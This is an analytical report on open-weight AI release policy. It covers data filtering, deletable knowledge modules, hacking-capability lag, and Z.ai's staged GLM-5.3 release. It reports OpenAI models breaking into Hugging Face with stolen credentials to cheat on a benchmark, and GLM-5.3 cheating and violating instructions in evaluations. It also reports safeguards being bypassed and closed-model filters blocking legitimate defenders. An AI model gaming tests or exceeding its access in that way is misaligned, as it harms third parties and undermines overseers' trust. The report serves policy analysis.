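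O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. The questions serve as a proxy for weapons knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. Because a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder test in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

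They then tried to break the protection and compared it with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Long further training on the filtered subject | Holds up well | Fails much sooner |
| The answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
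| Further training, with the answer also supplied | Fails | Fails |

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as the other methods withstood. The result for harmless text matters as much for ordinary users, because a company can unintentionally destroy circuit breaking by adapting a model to its own documents.

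When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with relevant information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find such a passage could read it without the model's help. That is true of a single fact, but a capable model might still help a novice make sense of many specialist papers.

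The study also gives limited grounds for generalising. The models were small, had no training as chatbots and were less capable than other open models of their size. The researchers tested only one field and used multiple-choice questions, which don't show whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

Filtering has worked less well on toxic text. Other teams that removed it from training data sometimes got models that were easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to obey. Even for scientific knowledge, the results depend on the details of the filtering. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective when they tried it on gpt-oss.

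#### What it costs to undo

O'Brien and colleagues admitted that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". Someone able to run the first hundred steps can probably run the rest for little more money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at less than $100.

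Maiwald's team also ran their own experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. When they removed viral proteins from the training data, the models became worse at predicting how viral proteins behave but stayed about as good at most other tasks. Training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost only about $80 in computing.

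Neither figure includes the cost of finding the right data, which could be the larger obstacle. WMDP reports a cost of more than $200,000 for its datasets and tests, which cover fairly harmless material. An attacker who wanted dangerous text would need to know what to look for. Most of the relevant protein sequences, however, are already in public databases.

Filtering therefore probably stops a novice who downloads a general chatbot and strips out its refusals. It would do much less against a trained biologist using a specialised model. Filtering was harder to undo in larger protein models, so it might become a serious obstacle in much larger ones, but the largest model in the study had only 3 billion parameters.

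### Modules that a developer can delete

A filtered model is of limited use to a vaccine laboratory, which needs the virology that was filtered out. The developer could train a second model for vetted users, but training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic.

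One method adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology modules always learn from them, while the shared part of the model learns from them only some of the time. Most of the knowledge specific to virology ends up in those modules, and deleting them removes it. A developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved laboratories and publish the weights without the virology modules.

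In their main experiment, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for any specialised code. Deleting a module left the model about as weak in that subject as if it had never been trained on it. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run produces 16 versions of the model. A developer who relied on filtering the training data would have to train each version separately.

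The method may also cope better with badly labelled data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) explained in *Beyond Data Filtering*, an earlier study of the same approach, that this matters because labelling harmful text is expensive. Larger models also learn more from each example, so even a little harmful text that slips past a filter could teach them something dangerous.

Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half their data. They scored each model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to perform equally well. On the subjects the models were supposed to lack, the filtered models scored 0.85, so they matched an ordinary model that had completed about 85 per cent of its training. The modular model scored 0.60, which still indicates some knowledge of those subjects, though part of the score probably reflects general skill at predicting text.

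#### Whether it would protect a large open model

The researchers repeated the work with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, those without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. But absolute ability is what would matter to somebody planning an attack, and Roland and colleagues note in their summary that the bigger models were still better at the subjects they had supposedly lost.

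Their test of tampering was also mild, using about half a million tokens of further training, roughly a 600th of what O'Brien's team used. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect a better-equipped one to recover some of the lost ability. So it is unknown whether deleting modules would hold up against the longer attack.

The researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models. Kimi K3 is more than 500 times the size of the largest model in the study.

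Amodei mentioned this research in his July statement on open weights, and AE Studio issued a press release about it. According to the release, Judd Rosenblatt, who co-wrote the paper, had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the strongest open models should be American ones with their dangerous capabilities removed first. That would be an attractive compromise between open and closed release, but it depends on a method that has so far worked only on small research models.

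### How much risk a release adds

A model with weak safeguards may still carry little marginal risk. In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to examine this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked anyone who claims that open models increase a risk to work through six steps:

1. Say what the threat is, and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
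3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Show evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had usually covered only some of the steps in assessing risk, and that there was too little research to establish the added risk from open models. The partial coverage explained some of the disagreement, because one researcher might describe how bad a biological attack would be while another asked whether a search engine would help the attacker just as much.

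#### A lag of four to seven months

Open models could do much less in 2024 than they can now. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the best recent measurement of open models' hacking ability. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well.

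| Open model | On 70 short hacking tasks | On a simulated 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier |

AISI summarised this as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The summary fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the long attack than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

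The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Results for hacking may not hold in other fields, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used outside data to estimate the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

#### What a lag shows about harm

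The lag between closed and open models shows how soon people can get an ability without the developer's monitoring. Estimating the harm also requires knowing how many people want to misuse the ability, how many of them the closed model's safeguards would have stopped, and how many targets are still vulnerable when the open model is released. AISI has supplied part of the fourth step in Kapoor's framework.

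AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and its value depends on how fast they work. Suppose a new closed model can find a type of flaw in hospital software, and an open model can do the same five months later. If hospitals repair their systems in four months, the open release adds little risk. If they need two years, attackers have 19 months to use the open model, which nobody can switch off.

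A short lag can also leave a large gap in ability between open and closed models when closed models improve quickly. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The open models in its study had only caught up with closed models from before those jumps, and AISI doesn't claim to know how soon they will match the later ones.

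Kimi K3, for example, trailed the leading American models on the simulated network attack, and The Decoder reported that it also failed the hardest levels of a benchmark based on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Open models can therefore be a few months behind the leading models and still be much worse at the hardest attacks.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 letter supporting open weights claimed that defenders need models as good as those attackers use. An incident earlier that month gave the signatories a real example.

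While OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, the models found a way onto the internet. OpenAI later explained that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and had broken into its servers to cheat, using stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws. Over a weekend, they spread through several of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to such tests.

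Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion. To analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, investigators first turned to closed models from commercial providers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

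The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the attacker's data or the exposed credentials left its systems. Fortune reported that the use of a Chinese model attracted more attention than the attack.

OpenAI took longer to work out what had happened. Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, shows that when Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the breach.

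#### What one case can prove

The breach shows that safeguards on closed models can block urgent, legitimate defence, and that defenders can use an open model instead. The models used in the attack were also closed, so keeping their weights private had not prevented it.

The incident can't show how often defenders run into this problem. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice, which most companies don't. The incident also doesn't show what attackers do with GLM-5.2, which AISI had found to be the most capable open model for hacking at the time of its tests.

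Closed laboratories could also solve part of the problem by approving investigators in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for some security work. But advance approval would not have kept the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's own systems. Approved defenders can also still lose access, as the EU's cybersecurity agency did in June.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This is good advice whether or not one supports publishing the next, more capable model.

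### Why biology may be different

Hugging Face announced the breach days after detecting it. By then it had fixed the vulnerability the intruders had used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the credentials. Defences against a new virus can't be put in place that fast, as Amodei argued in his reply to the letter. A model might help scientists design a vaccine quickly, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people.

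This is a strong reason not to treat the Hugging Face case as evidence about open weights in general.

The biological argument also has a weak point, because it assumes that a model's advice would remove the main obstacle to an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the usual tests measure little of this. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP-Bio doesn't directly measure a model's ability to help with a biological attack. So there is less direct evidence of danger in biology than in hacking, where AISI can watch a model attack a simulated network. But a pandemic could kill millions of people, so it would be reckless to wait for evidence of the same quality.

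A developer can treat biology and cybersecurity differently. It could filter the most dangerous virology out of its training data and keep the knowledge of software flaws that helped Hugging Face. Filtering also seems better suited to biology. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and their example is offensive hacking and defensive security.

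Biology isn't perfectly separable either, because the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make weapons.

### Whether outsiders find faults and get them fixed

Outsiders have found faults in open models and in the material used to build and test them. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He could search the dataset because it was public. The group behind it took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change models already trained on the old version.

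O'Brien and colleagues provide two smaller examples. They found and worked around the flaw in the public WMDP-Bio questions. They also tested models that another team had published after filtering toxic material from the training data, and found that some were no harder to retrain for harm than unfiltered models. Nobody could have run that test through a chat window, and it helped show which kinds of content are worth filtering.

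Evo 2, an open model of DNA, is a similar case. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, another team trained the public model on the missing genomes and improved some of the abilities that had worried the developers. This finding is valuable to anyone who was relying on the safeguard, but it didn't repair Evo 2.

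In these cases people corrected a dataset and a test, and learned something that may improve future models. Examples of people repairing a published model are harder to find. Outsiders noticed GPT-4o's flattery without its weights, and OpenAI could correct it for everyone because the model was closed. Public weights clearly help researchers find faults that can be found only by looking inside a model or retraining it, but they don't make those faults easier to fix for everyone.

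#### Why a fix cannot reach every copy

Unlike most phones, a file of model weights does not check for updates and install them. It does nothing until someone runs it, and it has no built-in way to contact its developer. A corrected version is another large file. Anyone with the old file has to hear about the new one, download it and check that it still works for their purpose.

Adapted models are harder to correct. If a company has trained an open model on its own records, a repair to the original doesn't carry over, so the company has to repeat its training on the repaired version. Nobody could make the owners of all the Qwen variants do this, and some have probably stopped maintaining their models.

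Hosting companies can spread a fix more widely by moving their customers to the corrected version, but no host has to switch, and customers may object. AISI lists as a benefit of open weights that a provider can't change or withdraw a model once somebody is using it. A hospital that has spent months checking one version for errors has good reason to keep that version, and a developer able to repair the hospital's copy could also change it for other reasons.

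## GLM-5.3: one release judged by three standards

In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, held back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model was unusually good at hacking. Z.ai did some of what supporters of each of the three views of responsible release want, and each group would judge the result differently.

### Two weeks in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. Customers could use it immediately through the company's API or a coding subscription costing $18 to $168 a month, and Z.ai promised to release the weights two weeks later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted that time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. A separate programme gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments.

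Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing the base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had expected some improvement, because it had deliberately let the model practise finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai wanted the model to be better at finding flaws but had not intended to double its predecessor's score at exploiting them.

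| Test (scores published by Z.ai, in per cent) | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws and confirming them | 84.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into working attacks | 54.4 | 24.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |

On launch day Baptista and Chen of Reuters pointed out that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results.

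Z.ai also tried the model on real software. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), it worked with researchers at Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and a Tencent laboratory. They reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Z.ai counted 1,097 of these as serious, but Axios describes that group as critical and high severity, while SemiAnalysis describes it as medium to high.

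Z.ai opened a public register of the flaws. On 18 August it listed 53 disclosed flaws and 2,383 under embargo, with their details still secret, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology company noze. One firm, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56 per cent of the total. noze read these figures as the results of a joint disclosure programme more than of a model, which is fair, since the count depends on how many teams took part and how much software they searched.

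This work shows what GLM-5.3 can find, but it gives little evidence of whether the model would refuse to help a criminal. Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection, which *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists as screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, and only the training comes with the download. Z.ai acknowledged on launch day that it could not control how people modified or used the public weights.

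The model card reports 16 benchmarks, three of them in cybersecurity. It gives no refusal rates, no tests of altered versions and no results from the safety work that caused the delay.

### Flash, the full weights and the licence

While Z.ai was still holding back GLM-5.3, it published the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has about 320 billion parameters, under the MIT licence. Many people had already tried Flash without knowing who made it, because Z.ai had offered it anonymously as "Ox Alpha" on OpenRouter and other platforms.

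Accounts differ slightly on when the full weights came out. noze's follow-up, also titled *GLM-5.3*, dates them to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline, which would mean a delay of 11 days. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) says they were published after about two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening.

GLM-5.2 had an ordinary MIT licence. GLM-5.3's licence is almost the same, but adds a condition for companies that sell a service that lets customers run or fine-tune the model. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion over any 12 months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The condition doesn't apply to finished products that build the model into particular features, or to services that only pass requests on to another host.

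Unlike BLOOM's licence, which lists forbidden uses, GLM-5.3's licence bans no use. Concentrating on hosts makes some sense because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and few people can run it themselves. A large host could screen requests for many customers at once. But the clause leaves out every smaller host, and a fraudster would surely prefer one of those to Microsoft or Amazon. The clause could also discourage the biggest cloud companies from competing with Z.ai's own API, and Z.ai may have wanted both the screening and the reduced competition.

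noze observes that the clause is enough to keep GLM-5.3 outside the Open Source Initiative's definition, although for nearly every company the licence works like MIT.

### What outside testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking released up to then, and estimated from several cybersecurity benchmarks combined that it was about four months behind the American frontier, including models available only to vetted users.

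Barry found a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on that index too, but it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The difference could come from the choice of benchmarks or closed models. Discussing an earlier CAISI report, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the agency probably has a political agenda. That report had put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind on a wider range of subjects, so CAISI doesn't always find Chinese models close to American ones.

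Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model mainly with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to security partners in April. All the tests ran in isolated environments.

On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On 100 tasks from Anthropic's private benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6 for Mythos Preview and none for Kimi K3. Those numbers are too small to rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, but they suggest that GLM-5.3 could do something earlier open models could not.

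Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model on current software. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack in a day, with less than an hour of a person's attention. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a researcher gave the smaller Flash model public information about two known flaws, and Flash combined them in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's time and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

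Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated tests but did not work on Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and, as Tom's Hardware noted, was considering a stock market listing when it published the report. Because it sells closed models, it has a reason to make an open one look dangerous. However, Z.ai has its own reason to make GLM-5.3 look capable, and the two companies roughly agree about the model's ability. CAISI's findings also broadly match Anthropic's. Anthropic's commercial interest matters more for the comparison of safeguards, which favors its own product. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3, but outsiders can't download Mythos Preview to check its results.

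The comparison with Mythos Preview also makes GLM-5.3 look close to the frontier. Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which by Z.ai's own figures was well behind Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building attacks.

A month later the testing company Irregular reported another kind of problem. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model carried out successful multistage attacks in some of Irregular's evaluations and violated instructions in others. Z.ai evidently knew that the model might cheat, since its benchmark footnotes describe removing files and limiting internet access to prevent it. The company treated cheating as a problem for scoring the tests and gave users no measurement of how often the model does it.

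### How rivals and users reacted

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 page and warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had signed the letter supporting open weights, though the letter also admitted that open weights carry risks.

DeepLearning.AI's article was much more cheerful and ended by asking Z.ai for more models. It argued that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed ExploitBench's hardest level in the July government tests. That was reasonable for K3, but Anthropic's 50 successful attacks with GLM-5.3 show how quickly reassurance based on one open model can become outdated when another is released.

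By 2 September people had downloaded the smaller model, Flash, 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, according to noze. Volunteers had made compressed versions of both that need less memory, and one compressed version of the full model had more than 74,000 downloads. Kumari reports that several developers also released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. But Tom's Hardware stressed that running the full model with its safeguards removed would take an enormous amount of computing power, which most amateurs would have to rent.

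### If weights should be public by default

Supporters of open release would approve of most of what Z.ai did. It published the weights, and the model card describes the test methods, including the time limits and the version of the testing software, in enough detail for others to repeat or dispute them. Z.ai also argued that an open world needs "an open shield" and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

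They could fairly complain about the two-week delay. noze pointed out that until the weights were released, nobody could use GLM-5.3 on code that has to stay inside a company's own systems. Hugging Face had been in a similar position in July, when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. The delay was short, but it affected the defenders the July letter was meant to help. These supporters would also dislike a licence that lets Z.ai decide who passes its review, and EleutherAI would want the training data, which Z.ai didn't disclose.

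A series of break-ins traced to GLM-5.3 would be strong evidence against the release if they exploited flaws that maintainers had no time to fix. Anthropic's sandboxed attacks show ability rather than use, so they aren't evidence of that kind. Researchers at the company Dream reported that open-source AI agents were behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but their report came out the week GLM-5.3 launched, before anyone could download the weights.

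### If publication should meet conditions

Z.ai widened access to GLM-5.3 in steps, as Thinking Machines recommends, and followed that recommendation more closely than Thinking Machines had with Inkling. It also explained publicly why it was waiting.

Z.ai announced the publication date before it had finished testing, which is a problem because a safety test can stop a release only if the developer is willing to miss the date. Z.ai published on time or slightly early. It may have found nothing that justified a longer wait, but outsiders can't tell, because the model card contains neither the results nor any threshold that would have made Z.ai stop the release. OpenAI, by contrast, published numbers for gpt-oss that critics could dispute.

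Z.ai had some warning about what to test. CAISI (2026) had finished an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software. A useful report on GLM-5.3 would have shown whether the new protections fixed this and whether they still worked after retraining.

The early release of Flash is harder to defend. If Z.ai held back the larger model because of its hacking ability, it should have shown that Flash lacked that ability. Anthropic's test suggests that Flash had it.

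GLM-5.3 also does badly on marginal risk when compared with other open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss had been about level with an existing rival on most biology tests, whereas by Z.ai's own figures GLM-5.3 was far ahead of Kimi K3 at building attacks. If closed models are included in the comparison, the release added no new capabilities, but it let people get existing capabilities in a file, without going through a company that could refuse them.

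Someone who wants conditions on open release could therefore approve of the procedure and still reject the result. The things most likely to change that judgement are published tests of altered versions of the model and a statement of what finding would have delayed its release. Özcan and colleagues would probably have told Z.ai to keep GLM-5.3 on its servers until the company had credible evidence of safety.

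### If access should stay controlled

Closed laboratories keep their strongest hacking functions restricted after launch, whereas Z.ai's restriction ended within two weeks. People who favour controlled access would say that the hosted version was the responsible release and Z.ai should have stopped there.

The register of flaws supports them. On 18 August about 98 per cent of the listed flaws were still secret. A maintainer may already have fixed a flaw that is under embargo, but an embargo usually exists because some users are still exposed. A week later, if noze's date is right, anyone with the hardware could use the same model to look for the same flaws in the same software.

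The order of events also reversed the test-first rule Dario Amodei had proposed in July. CAISI's findings on GLM-5.3 appeared after people had downloaded the two models hundreds of thousands of times, whereas government testers had published results on Kimi K3 before its weights were due.

Defenders had more than Z.ai's two weeks, however. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since April and had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That four-month lead is the best argument for controlled access in this case. It also suggests that the GLM-5.3 release did less damage than it would have done in April, at least to software that the partners had checked and that had since been repaired.

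This view would look weaker if maintainers used GLM-5.3 to fix flaws faster than attackers exploited them. It would also look weaker if another developer had been about to publish an equally capable model, since Z.ai's restraint would then have gained very little time. Incident reports and records of how quickly people repair their software might settle these questions, but sandboxed benchmarks can't.

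### Whether delaying weights is becoming customary

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) was among the articles that reported his view. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights with more sophistication.

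The delay was ordinary. Moonshot had planned a gap of up to 11 days between offering Kimi K3 on its own service and publishing the weights, about the same as Z.ai's if noze has the date right. Z.ai differed by explaining its delay. An explanation matters for a norm because others can hold the company to it next time. But the delay is also good for business, since anyone who wants the model during the gap has to buy access from the developer.

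Outside China, OpenAI also delayed gpt-oss twice in 2025, and Thinking Machines held back Inkling-Small in July 2026 until it had finished testing. By contrast, Casper and colleagues examined the documents of 16 models from 2025 and found no mention of staged release. The practice has probably become more common among developers of the strongest open models, but three companies with different tests and waiting times don't yet amount to a shared expectation.

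The practice also hasn't faced a difficult case. As long as GLM-5.3 remains the open model with the greatest hacking ability, no rival has had to decide what to do with a more dangerous one. Z.ai lost little by delaying, and it controlled the schedule. Other developers also imitated GPT-2's staged release for a few months in 2019, but most of them stopped.

Z.ai's next release will show more clearly than this one whether a norm is forming. If the company waits again, also holds back the smaller model and publishes what it tested, the August delay will look like the start of one. The most convincing sign would be any developer missing a promised date for releasing weights because it found a problem in testing.
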